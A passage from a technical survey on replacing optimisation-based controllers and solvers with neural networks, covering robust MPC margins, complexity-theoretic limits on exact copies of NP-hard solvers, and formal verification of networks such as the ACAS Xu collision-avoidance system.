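A large jump in the solver's actions is unlikely for the reactor, however. The network's slope was at most 3.5 and it matched the solver's action at every training point to within 0.0014, so the solver's actions at two training points 0.012 apart can differ by no more than about 0.045. A pendulum that can swing up to either side would be a harder case, because a network with a limited slope cannot match both sides of a large jump.

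The theorem is proved, but applying it to this reactor depends on two numerical estimates and an unchecked condition. An engineer who needs a strict guarantee would have to replace the estimates with proven bounds.

### The price of the margins

The second example of Alsmeier and colleagues is a drone that moves only up and down. Its altitude has to stay between −20 and 40 metres and its velocity between −25 and 25 metres per second. They allowed the network's thrust, which is limited to between −30 and 30 newtons, to be wrong by up to 3 newtons. Differences between states can grow by a factor of up to 1.05 per step, and 29 steps ahead the margin has grown to about 9.4 on each side. This cuts the range allowed for the planned altitude by about 31% and that for the planned velocity by about 37%. By step 46 the margin would exceed 25, leaving no allowed planned velocity, so a horizon of 50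 steps is impossible with this design. In the reactor, the same formula gives a cut of about 25% nine steps ahead.

A smaller ε reduces the margins but requires more data. Halving both ε and the permitted training error halves the margins due to the network and the covering radius. For the reactor, this again means solving 16 times as many problems.

Tube MPC, a different kind of robust design, can make the margins grow more slowly. It assumes that a simple feedback controller will correct deviations from the plan. In the scalar example, the rule u = −0.7x halves each deviation at every step, so the total never exceeds 2ε, however long the horizon. Without feedback, it reaches 26ε after ten steps. Alsmeier and colleagues mention this option but point out that adding feedback isn't enough, since someone would also have to prove that the deviations shrink.

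For linear systems, Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, leave the solver unchanged and move the network's training targets slightly inward from the actuator limits, so that a small network error can't push an action past them. They use the optimal cost as the Lyapunov function. If the error is small enough, the state stays in a region where this cost is below a fixed level. Li and You proved that the state converges to a set whose size is proportional to the error. In an earlier analysis, the size was proportional to the square root of the error, so making the error 100 times smaller now shrinks the guaranteed set 100-fold instead of tenfold.

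Li and You also give the first explicit widths and depths sufficient for such a copy, and these do not depend directly on the number of regions. If the permitted error shrinks as the state nears the target, the network can be much smaller for the same final accuracy. These are existence results, meaning they show that a suitable network exists, and Li and You say that how to train one to the required accuracy is beyond the scope of their work. For a trained ReLU network, *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) uses mixed-integer optimisation to compute the worst-case error and its slope exactly. These values can then be used to prove stability for that set of weights.

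### Bounding the cost instead of the action

A large difference in action may raise the control cost only slightly, so a bound on that difference can be stricter than stability requires. Wang and colleagues instead bound the cost of the network's plan. Their network outputs the whole sequence of ten pump inputs for the two water tanks, so the shifted-plan argument for ordinary MPC applies to it directly.

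Suppose the network's plan is feasible and costs 4 more than the best plan, and the first step of the plan costs 10. The rest of the plan, extended by the backup controller, then costs at least 6 less than the best plan did before the step. The optimal cost has therefore fallen by at least 6, even though the network was not optimal. In general the extra cost may be as large as

η‖x‖² + β

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target, η is smaller than the weight that the step cost gives to this distance, and β is a constant. If β is zero, the state converges to the target itself. Otherwise it converges to a neighbourhood whose radius is proportional to the square root of β.

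The argument fails if the plan breaks a limit, and the raw network's plans were feasible for only 38.56% of the 6,372 starting states in the data set. Wang and colleagues therefore added a correction that replaces the nonlinear model with a linear one around the network's plan, finds a nearby plan that obeys the limits in the linear model, and repeats. They proved that this converges to a feasible plan if the network's plan is close enough to one. After at most ten rounds, all but about five of the plans (99.92%) were feasible. The network had been trained on these same states, so new states may be harder. The corrected controller was still about 105 times faster than the solver.

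Wang and colleagues split the region into parts to bound the extra cost across it. In each part, they computed a lower bound on the optimal cost and estimated an upper bound on the network's cost from 165 samples. With 99% confidence, each estimated bound holds for at least 95% of the states in its part, but the theorem requires it to hold for all of them. The confidence also applies to each part separately, and the algorithm made these estimates in up to 200 rounds, so one or two could fail even at the stated confidence. The stability theorem is sound and doesn't require tightened constraints, but the tank controller has not yet been proven to meet its conditions.

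### Training only policies with a stability proof

DAgger lets a partly trained policy control the system, which is risky on a real machine. In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let a policy take control only if it has passed a stability test. Their expert is an MPC controller that steers a small vehicle along an indoor track at 0.15 metres per second.

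The test searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function, V = xᵀPx, where x contains the vehicle's position and heading errors and their rates of change. The network's curved activation functions make an exact calculation difficult, so the test uses only the fact that their slopes lie between 0 and 1. Stability follows if every eigenvalue of a matrix built from P, the vehicle model and the network's weights is negative. Training penalises weights that come close to failing. If a new policy fails, the algorithm searches for nearby weights that pass, and if it finds none, it keeps the previous policy.

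All six learned policies passed. Data collected with DAgger reduced the sideways tracking error for each of the three training objectives, for example from 5.65 to 4.66 centimetres for plain imitation. The best policy reached 3.88 centimetres, slightly better than the MPC expert's 4.15, although another policy matched the expert's steering more closely.

The stability proof covers less than the experiment. It uses a linear model and leaves out the effect of road curvature, because Vu and colleagues assume that a separate steering term compensates for it. They derive the test for a network that receives the four error variables. The network on the vehicle had eight inputs, including four curvature values, the speed and the previous steering angle, but neither of the two error rates. The test also does not show that the vehicle will stay in the lane or within the steering limits. During data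 collection the MPC expert could intervene, so the vehicle did not rely on the proof alone.

Vu and colleagues prove stability from the vehicle model and the network's weights. The MPC controller supplies only the training data and is not used in the proof. One advantage is that the proof doesn't depend on how closely the network imitates the controller, but the controller's handling of constraints does not carry over to the copy.

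### What the copy does not inherit

None of these theorems preserves the original controller's optimality. When the constraints are tightened, the network copies a robust solver that is more cautious than the original. The drone's planned thrust, for instance, is limited to 27 newtons instead of 30. Since 9.81 newtons of that thrust support the drone's weight, its greatest planned upward acceleration falls by about 15%. The network's own error adds further cost, and the theorem of Alsmeier and colleagues does not limit how much. The condition of Wang and colleagues limits the extra cost of each plan, but they have not proved that their controller meets it everywhere.

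The copy's guarantee also covers a smaller operating region. The original controller works from any state that has a plan within the real limits, but the copy is guaranteed to work only from states that have a plan within the tightened limits. A drone that is still climbing near its maximum altitude may have a safe plan under the original controller but none under the robust design. The copy may well cope in such a state, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. For the linear copies of Li and You, the guaranteed region is a set of states with low optimal cost, which lies strictly inside the region where the solver has a plan.

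Copying also leaves the controller with less tolerance for other errors. In the reactor, the robust solver can withstand disturbances of up to 0.0035 per step. The network's permitted error takes up 0.0025 of this, which leaves 0.001 for noise and model error combined.

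## Limits from complexity theory on copying solvers for hard problems

A ReLU network can represent any linear MPC law exactly, although it may have to be very large. Size is the main obstacle in routing and scheduling. A network can reproduce an exact solver's answers on every routing problem with ten customers, but probably no network of manageable size can do so on every problem with a thousand.

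### What makes a problem hard

Theorists count an algorithm as fast if its running time grows no faster than n^k, where n is the size of the problem and k is a constant. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has short evidence that a fast algorithm can check. For example, "Is there a tour of these 20 cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone can add up the 20 distances in a proposed tour. Finding such a tour may take much longer, since 20 cities allow about 60 million billion different tours.

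A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour, is NP-hard. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that either this problem and tens of thousands of others all have fast algorithms or none of them do. Whether they do is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*.

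Small changes can make an easy problem NP-hard. The scheduling problem with the 2-, 3- and 7-hour jobs stays easy for any number of jobs and deadlines. A scheduler can solve it by filling the timetable from the end, each time choosing the longest remaining job whose deadline allows it to finish then. But the problem becomes NP-hard if some jobs' finishing times count more than others'.

Proving that a problem is NP-hard does not prove that it needs exponential time. Many theorists used to assume that 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, needed exponential time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this assumption with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. OpenAI had announced a similar algorithm shortly before. Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time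 Refutation* (2026) points out that OpenAI's result does not improve on the best exact algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which still take about 2^n steps for n cities. OpenAI's result has no practical effect on 3-SAT either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory.

### Why a small network is unlikely to be exact

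Suppose that for every n, a network could find the shortest tour for every set of n cities, and that the size of these networks grew no faster than n^k for some fixed k. Running a network takes only additions, multiplications and comparisons, so if the weights have a reasonable number of digits, a logic circuit of polynomial size can do the same work. Adding up the distances in the network's tour would then settle whether any tour is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. A fast program can translate every problem in NP into a question of this kind, so every problem in NP would have circuits of polynomial size.

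P/poly is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, so these networks would put NP inside P/poly. Most theorists believe that NP is not inside P/poly, partly because Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if it were, an infinite hierarchy of problem classes above NP would collapse to its second level. Theorists believe that the classes in this hierarchy are distinct.

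P/poly allows a different circuit for each problem size and sets no limit on the time needed to find it. The argument therefore holds however long training takes, as long as the resulting network has polynomial size. It also covers networks that build a tour one city at a time, because running a polynomial-size network once for each of n cities still takes polynomial work.

This limit rests on the unproven assumption that NP lacks polynomial-size circuits, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that concerns circuits built from additions and multiplications. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that these circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the result doesn't prove the assumption.

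The argument concerns how network size grows with problem size, so it allows exact networks for any fixed problem size. Dynamic programming finds the length of the shortest tour of n cities using only additions and minimums, in roughly n²2^n operations. A ReLU network can do both, since min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). This construction needs on the order of 100,000 units for 10 cities, which is practical, but nearly a trillion for 30 cities.

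The argument applies only to networks that are right on every instance, so it does not limit average performance. A network could fail on one instance in a million, or always be slightly wrong, without contradicting it. Engineers may also need only an easy subclass, such as the schedules above in which all finishing times count equally, and a small network may be exact on all of those.

### Checking an answer and proving it optimal

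Checking whether a tour is feasible takes only simple arithmetic, as it did for the late job in the three-job schedule. When a network proposes a tour, such as one of 1,040 kilometres, the work of checking it grows only in proportion to the number of stops.

If every shortest tour had a short proof that no shorter tour exists, the travelling salesman question would be in coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has short evidence that a fast program can check. For example, to show that no tour is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, someone could present the shortest tour, at 1,040 kilometres, with its proof. Since every problem in NP translates into a question about tours, NP and coNP would then be equal, which most theorists also disbelieve.

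This is a statement about the whole set of instances, and many individual instances have short proofs. Branch and bound produces a proof each time it finishes, but that proof can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Some easier problems always have short proofs. For a linear program, a dual solution provides one.

Many hybrid designs rely on this asymmetry by checking the network's answer and using a fallback if it fails. The check blocks every illegal answer, but whether a legal one replaces it depends on the fallback. In the plain travelling salesman problem, finding a replacement is trivial because visiting the cities in any order is legal. But if each customer has a time window for delivery, even deciding whether a legal route exists is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP). Unless P = NP, no fast fallback can always find a legal route when one exists, so designers need another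 option, such as leaving a customer for the next day.

A check cannot restore completeness either. When the network fails to produce a legal route, the check shows only that this attempt failed, not whether a legal route exists.

### Why the training data may be too easy

The same asymmetry affects the generation of training data for hard problems. One quick way to generate travelling salesman problems with known solutions is to place all the cities on a circle, where the shortest tour follows the circle. A network trained on these problems could score perfectly on new ones of the same kind without learning to handle cities inside the circle.

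In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved that, if NP ≠ coNP, no polynomial-time generator of labelled data can produce every instance of an NP-hard yes-or-no problem. They also showed that labelling the instances it does produce is a strictly easier problem than the original. Such a generator uses random coin flips to produce an instance together with its correct label. Anyone who knows the flips can rerun the generator and confirm the label, so the flips are short evidence for either answer. If the generator could produce every instance, every "no" would have short evidence, and NP would equal coNP.

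The same reasoning applies to routing problems paired with their shortest tours, since the coin flips would be a short proof that each tour is optimal.

The theorem does not establish how many instances the generator misses, or whether anyone would meet them in practice. The easier problem can also still be difficult. For example, yes-or-no questions about a large number's factors have short proofs for either answer, but nobody knows a fast factoring algorithm for an ordinary computer. In the worst case, though, the generated problem is trivial. Yehuda and colleagues constructed an NP-hard problem for which, with any fast generator, the first bit of almost every large generated instance reveals its label. That problem is artificial, but they suspect that many NP-hard problems have milder forms of the same defect.

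One experiment used the database problem of deciding whether the results of one query always lie within the results of another. The researchers labelled a small set of query pairs with an exact solver and made 99 variants of each pair by rewriting it in ways that preserve the answer. After training on 15 million pairs, their networks averaged 94.2% accuracy on new pairs made in the same way. Accuracy was lower on the complete set of 537,477,120 pairs of very short queries, even though always answering "no" would have been right more than 90% of the time there. It fell further on 250,000 long pairs that the solver had labelled directly. Both sets also had a different mix of query lengths from the training data, so the rewriting may not explain the whole drop.

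Yehuda and colleagues claim only that data for training and testing is hard to obtain. They state that they do not show what networks can or cannot learn, and that a network might learn to solve an NP-hard problem given a large enough set of correct labels. The theorem also does not cover methods that need no labels, such as reinforcement learning.

Distillation can also avoid the theorem, because an exact solver may take exponential time to produce its labels. The long computing time limits engineers to fewer or smaller problems. If they instead set a time limit and discard every problem the solver hasn't finished, the theorem applies again as long as the limit grows only polynomially with problem size. The discarded problems are the ones that would take the solver longest, so a test set made the same way also leaves out such problems.

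### Guarantees on the worst answer

Some fast algorithms give up optimality but still guarantee how bad an answer can be. Christofides' algorithm does this for metric travelling salesman problems, in which going directly from one city to another is never longer than a detour through a third. Its tour is at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one:

1. It finds the shortest set of roads that connects all the cities, called a minimum spanning tree. The best tour with one road removed also connects them, so the tree is no longer than the best tour.
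2. It finds the cities where an odd number of the tree's roads meet and joins them in pairs as cheaply as possible. A tour of these cities alone need not be longer than the best tour of all the cities. Taking alternate legs of that tour gives two ways to pair them up, and the cheaper way is at most half as long as the best tour.
3. It makes a round trip that uses every selected road once, skipping cities it has already visited. Skipping never adds distance.

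If the best tour is 1,000 kilometres long, Christofides' algorithm finds one of at most 1,500. A learned policy has no such guarantee, even if its tours are on average close to optimal and it beats Christofides' algorithm on nearly every problem. Engineers can run both and keep the shorter tour, which is then also at most 1.5 times the optimal length. This only requires comparing the two lengths, which is much easier than proving either tour optimal.

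For some problems, even a modest approximation ratio is hard to guarantee. Suppose a planner has a list of pairs of conflicting jobs and wants to cancel as few jobs as possible so that no conflict remains. This is the vertex cover problem. A simple algorithm picks any remaining conflict, cancels both jobs and repeats. Every solution must cancel at least one job from each of these pairs, so the algorithm cancels at most twice as many jobs as necessary. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of such results, an OpenAI model proved in September 2026 that guaranteeing any fixed ratio below 2 is NP-hard. Polynomial-size networks that guaranteed a ratio of 1.9 on every list of conflicts would therefore also put NP inside P/poly.

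### Which planning problems suit a fixed network

In planning, the policy chooses one action at a time until it reaches a goal. Finding plans is hard in general, but some kinds of planning problem have simple policies that work for any number of objects. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) studies how large a network such a policy needs. Relational networks, which include graph neural networks and transformers, reuse the same weights for every object or group of objects, so one network accepts problems of any size. Its depth is the number of layers, and its breadth is the largest number of objects it relates to each other at once.

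The analysis works backwards from the goal. To clear block B when block A is on top of it, a robot must clear A, empty its hand and then lift A. While emptying its hand, it must not put anything on A. The width of a problem is roughly the number of conditions the planner has to protect in this way while it works on the next one. If the width stays constant as objects are added, and achieving the conditions in order loses nothing, a network of fixed breadth can carry out the search. In the general construction, the network's depth grows with the length of the plan, but simple rules for choosing the next subgoal can make it shallower.

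For problems with a single goal, Mao and colleagues found that fixed breadth is enough in five of six standard planning domains. Fixed depth is also enough in only one of them, Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms. The exception for breadth is Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, where a bad push can permanently block the way. They expect that no fixed-size network solves Sokoban in general, but they have not proved this, because their theorems only show what network size is sufficient.

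The predictions were tested on networks trained with reinforcement learning on small problems and then run on larger ones. In a simple delivery domain, a network with three layers solved every problem with 10 cities but only 30% of those with 30 cities and 23% of those with 50. A network with n/5 + 1 layers for n cities (3 layers for 10 cities, 11 for 50) solved every problem at every size. These networks did not copy a solver, but a copy with three layers would have the same limit, because each layer can pass information only a short way along the roads.

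A policy can be complete even when its network has too little depth. In a task that required clearing one particular block, a three-layer network succeeded every time, even with 50 blocks, but it took 15.7 steps on average, compared with 3.5 for a network whose depth grew with the number of blocks. Success was easy because a policy can keep putting blocks on the table at random until the right one is clear.

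A similar loss occurs when a problem has several goals. In the delivery domain and three of the others, a policy can reach all the goals by achieving them one at a time. A truck that delivers ten parcels this way completes every delivery but may cross the same city ten times, and finding the shortest combined route is again a hard problem.

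## Exhaustive checking of finished networks: aircraft collision avoidance and other cases

Researchers have applied exhaustive verification most often to a set of small networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### From a 2-gigabyte table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems called ACAS X, whose rules come from dynamic programming. Seven numbers describe the state of an encounter with another aircraft: its distance, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For each state, a table scores five possible pieces of advice. Four are turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees a second (weak) or 3 degrees a second (strong). The fifth, "clear of conflict", means no avoiding turn is needed. The scores balance the risk of collision against the nuisance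 of unnecessary alerts, and the system gives the advice with the best score.

The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Its designers removed states in regions where the scores vary smoothly, which left about 120 million states and just over 2 gigabytes. That was still too large for certified aircraft computers, where a size under 120 megabytes would be acceptable. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical times and five possible previous pieces of advice. Only one runs at a time, which removed the delay, and the total size stayed about the same.

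Ordinary squared error was a poor training objective because the two best pieces of advice often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap their ranking. Julian and colleagues added a heavier penalty for errors that make the best advice look worse or the other advice look better. This raised the large network's agreement with the table's turning advice from 72–74% of cases to 90–94%.

They then simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise, counting a near-collision when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The table's rate corresponds to about 1,472 near-collisions. The first set of 45 networks had about 1,846, or 25% more. After two changes to the training data, the networks had 1,451. That is 21 fewer than the table, a difference that could easily be chance, so the final networks were about as safe as the table on average, at a thousandth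 of its size.

### Checking one decision at a time

A ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. Once every unit's setting is fixed, the whole network is linear and easy to check. The two-unit network for the rule u = −0.7x, cut off at −1 and 1, has four combinations of settings. One is impossible because it would require x to be both above 1.43 and below −1.43. In the other three, u equals 1, −0.7x or −1, each on its own range of x. Checking these three cases proves that u always stays between −1 and 1.

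The published ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, which gives 2^300 combinations of on and off states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that avoids checking most of them. It searches for a violation, meaning an input in the region for which the output breaks the property. It first treats each unit's input and output as unrelated variables and solves the remaining linear equations, then repairs the units whose outputs don't match their inputs. It splits a unit into separate on and off cases only after repairing that unit five times. It also derives bounds that show many units to be always on or always off. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property is proved. The worst case still takes exponential time, and Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete.

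They tested ten properties. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with an intruder directly ahead. They also proved a property of the "clear of conflict" score for distant, slow intruders in 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing, but the attempts on the other four timed out. In one network, the search found an input for which the advice was inconsistent with the table. Katz and colleagues planned to correct this by retraining, whereas a hybrid design would keep part of the table on board for such cases.

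These are all open-loop properties, which concern a single decision, so proving them doesn't prove that aircraft stay apart. Suppose a property requires the network to advise a turn whenever an intruder is ahead. A network that alternates between left and right turns every second satisfies it, but the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder.

A closed-loop check has to include the motion of the aircraft. *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues) did this by starting from a set of positions, computing all the advice the networks could give there, moving the whole set forward and repeating. It verified ten scenarios as safe, including a head-on approach and two tail chases, but each covered only a small set of starting positions. In one tail chase, the computation ran out of memory even on a small set when the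 position was uncertain in both horizontal directions.

### Working backwards from collisions

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to cover all encounters within the system's operating range. Their assumptions favoured the networks. Sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows advice instantly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. Every encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. The method has six steps:

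1. Round the state before it reaches the network, at first to 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and a computer can simply run it on each one.
2. Divide all near-collisions into cells. There are 4 cells for position, 11 for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for heading and 5 for the previous advice. Each combination comes in two versions, one with both aircraft at the same altitude and one with the vertical gap closing. This gives 1,267,200 cells.
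3. For each cell, compute where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. For a known turn rate the motion is linear and reversible, so this calculation is exact.
4. Run the networks on every rounded state in that earlier set. Keep only the states in which they would have given the advice that leads to the cell, and repeat from step 3.
5. Stop when no states are left, which proves that no encounter leads to this cell, or when the trail goes back to a valid starting distance. In the second case, the rounded system has a near-collision.
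6. Replay that encounter with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, halve one of the rounding steps and search again.

Bak and Tran proved that, with enough refinement, the search shows either that the rounded system is safe or that the original networks have a near-collision. Even if the rounded system is safe, the original networks may fail, because they can give different advice for the exact state than for the rounded one.

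The search usually took less than a minute to find a near-collision that also occurred with the original networks. In the most worrying example, an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the aircraft flies at 114 and is already moving away from the intruder's path. Bak and Tran's starting positions and speeds imply that the intruder would pass about 4,300 feet away if the aircraft flew straight. Instead, the networks advise a long right turn that takes the aircraft back into the intruder's path, and the two come within 254 feet of each other.

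In another example, the aircraft was on a collision course at 140 feet per second when the intruder came into range. The networks advised a right turn almost at once, but a near-collision still followed about a minute later. The aircraft already had enough room to avoid the intruder, although Bak and Tran suggest that a longer detection range might have helped. At that speed, a continuous strong turn traces a circle about 5,400 feet across, and the aircraft started more than 6,000 feet from the intruder's path, so circling would have kept it over 500 feet away.

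Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, the search covered 3.7 million cells in 32 minutes on a large server and proved the rounded system safe. This result has limited practical value because 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres an hour, faster than an airliner cruises. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, the original networks again allowed a near-collision, with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation, just under the 500-foot limit.

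The proof would be more useful if the aircraft used the rounded system itself, because it would then apply to the system on board, as long as the assumptions about sensors, speeds and intruders held. Bak and Tran point out that networks with a rounding step behave like a large lookup table, which could make them easier to certify, though rounding reduces performance, usually by a small amount.

They also searched for the failures by random simulation, running 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same ideal conditions. A batch contained about 17 near-collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the vertical gap was closing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. In those encounters, random simulation found no failures at aircraft speeds above 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found them at speeds up to 964. An engineer who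 ran only one batch with a closing gap would probably have concluded that the system had no such failures.

### Whether the table would fail too

These results show that the compressed system is unsafe, but not that compression made it unsafe, because Bak and Tran did not run the original table on the same encounters. Dynamic programming guarantees the lowest expected cost in its model of encounters, not that aircraft stay apart in every encounter. The table may therefore allow a rare near-collision if preventing it would require a great many extra alerts. The networks' training data also came from the reduced table, which had already lost some of the full table's precision.

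Some evidence suggests that the networks could have inherited their failures from the table. In simulations by Julian and colleagues, the table had about as many near-collisions as the final networks, although sensor noise may have caused many of them. For the vertical version of the system, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) note in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that earlier work had shown the original ACAS X proposal to be unsafe.

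Other evidence suggests that the networks introduced errors. Katz and colleagues found a direct disagreement between a network and the table, and the first set of 45 networks had more near-collisions than the table in the same simulations. One of Bak and Tran's near-collisions also looks like the result of a copying error. Shortly before it, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, so a consistent table would have the same scores for both, but a network receives them as opposite ends of its input range and has to learn that they are equivalent.

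Irfan, Julian and colleagues directly compared a table with its networks in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They used an early prototype of a related system for small drones, whose 50 networks had half as many units as the ACAS Xu networks. The networks' advice matched the table's in 94.4% of states. The analysis divided the possible encounters into 34.6 million cells and followed all the reachable ones forward, with the drone's speed fixed at 186 feet per second and the intruder's at 142.

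If both aircraft hold their exact turn rates, the networks provably keep them at least 1,000 feet apart at the moment they lose vertical separation. For the table, the analysis could prove a separation of only 781 feet. The same comparison with uncertain turn rates, and with encounters that begin at the same altitude, gave the following results.

| Encounter | Uncertainty in turn rate | Separation proved for the table | Separation proved for the networks |
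|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical gap closing | none | 781 feet | 1,000 feet |
| Vertical gap closing | 0.1° per second | 410 feet | 819 feet |
| Vertical gap closing | 0.2° per second | 280 feet | 475 feet |
| Same altitude | none | 2,756 feet | 2,601 feet |
| Same altitude | 0.5° per second | 460 feet | 820 feet |

In this setting, the method proved the networks safe whenever it proved the table safe, and in two of the rows it proved only the networks safe. The figures are lower bounds from a method that overestimates where the aircraft can go, and it may overestimate more for the table, so they don't show that the networks kept the aircraft further apart. The proof shows that networks can keep aircraft safely apart even when they disagree with the table in 5.6% of states.

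The two studies are compatible. When Bak and Tran fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, their method also proved the rounded ACAS Xu networks safe, in about a minute. The near-collisions in their random simulations mostly involved large differences in speed. In near-collisions at equal altitude, the intruder averaged 998 feet per second and the aircraft 133. Irfan and colleagues did not test such speed combinations. Replaying Bak and Tran's encounters with the original table would show whether the table fails in the same cases, and each replay would need only about one decision per simulated second.

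### A proof with no time limit

Most closed-loop tools check a system only for a fixed number of seconds. Teuber and colleagues instead start from a control envelope, a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state. For a car following another car, the envelope always permits full braking, and permits other accelerations only if the gap is large enough. A separate proof shows that any controller that obeys the envelope never causes a crash, however long the trip. This guarantee extends to a network if one can prove that the network chooses a permitted action in every relevant state. That requires checking only single decisions, so tools of the same general kind as Reluplex can do it.

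They applied this to VCAS, an open-source system whose networks imitate the vertical advice of ACAS X, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute". An envelope for vertical collision avoidance already existed. They checked eight networks, each for a different piece of previous advice, against intruders in level flight. The tool proved that the two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe. For each of the other six, it listed every region of unsafe inputs in about four to five and a half hours, finding between 5,259 and 49,428 regions. In one case, the network reversed previous advice to climb and advised a descent, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

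The two proofs leave out "clear of conflict" advice and cover only encounters that start in a state from which the envelope guarantees safety. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, a partial search found failures for both these networks as well.

Bak and Tran acknowledge that no advice can prevent every collision if a faster intruder deliberately manoeuvres towards the aircraft. Bounding the probability of collision may therefore be more realistic than proving that none can happen. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) takes this approach for networks based on VCAS.

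### Worst-case errors in control and power grids

For learned MPC, a verifier can compare the network with the solver over every state for which the solver has a plan. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write both as one optimisation problem. Each ReLU unit has a binary variable for whether it is on or off. When the model is linear and the cost quadratic, equations and inequalities describe the solver's optimal action exactly, with further binary variables for which constraints are active. Branch and bound then searches for the state in which the two actions differ most.

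The test case was a power converter with two state variables, current and voltage. The designers first built a robust MPC controller that tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in its action. They then trained a network with two layers of 50 units on 5,000 examples. Throughout the region where the robust controller has a plan, the network's action differed from the controller's by at most 0.073. This is below 0.1, so the network satisfies the constraints and keeps the robust form of stability there.

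The mixed-integer method finds the largest error directly, without the dense grid and estimated slope that Alsmeier and colleagues needed for their reactor. But it requires a linear model, and the reactor was nonlinear. The converter's model was a linear approximation, so the proof does not cover any difference between the model and the real device.

Schwan and colleagues also checked a network trained on an ordinary MPC controller, which had no robustness margins to absorb the network's largest error of 0.24. They instead proved stability by checking that the solver's optimal cost falls after every action the network takes. This guarantee was weaker. It applies only in some neighbourhood of the target, and the region that the method could confirm was much smaller than the one in which the original controller works. They found that this test verifies more networks than one based on the largest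 error and its slope, as in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, but takes more computation.

The same technique can measure how badly a network breaks constraints. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, applied it to networks that imitate a solver for electricity grids. The solver chooses how much each power station generates, so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost and no line is overloaded. For grids with up to 300 connection points, they computed the worst violation over the whole range of demands, the largest distance from the optimal decision, and the largest extra cost above the optimum. The true worst case was up to ten times as bad as the worst one found by sampling.

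The worst cases lay at the edge of the range of demands used in training. Training on a wider range than would occur in use made them less severe. This remedy is useful because it requires only more solved examples, but engineers have to repeat the worst-case computation to know how much it helped.

### Planning policies

In planning, the number of reachable states often grows exponentially with the number of objects, so a verifier can't check them one by one. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, group states by the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about each state.

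For example, suppose a delivery truck must never run out of fuel between depots. The questions might be whether the truck is at a depot and whether it has at least 10 litres left. The answers divide the states into four groups, however many parcels and cities there are. For each pair of groups, the verifier checks whether the first contains any state in which the network would choose an action leading to the second. If no chain of such steps connects the starting states to a group that includes a truck out of fuel between depots, the policy is safe from every starting state.

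The answer can be a false alarm, because a chain may enter a group at one state and leave it from another although no single journey does both. Adding questions makes the groups smaller and can remove the false alarm, but the number of groups may double with each question.

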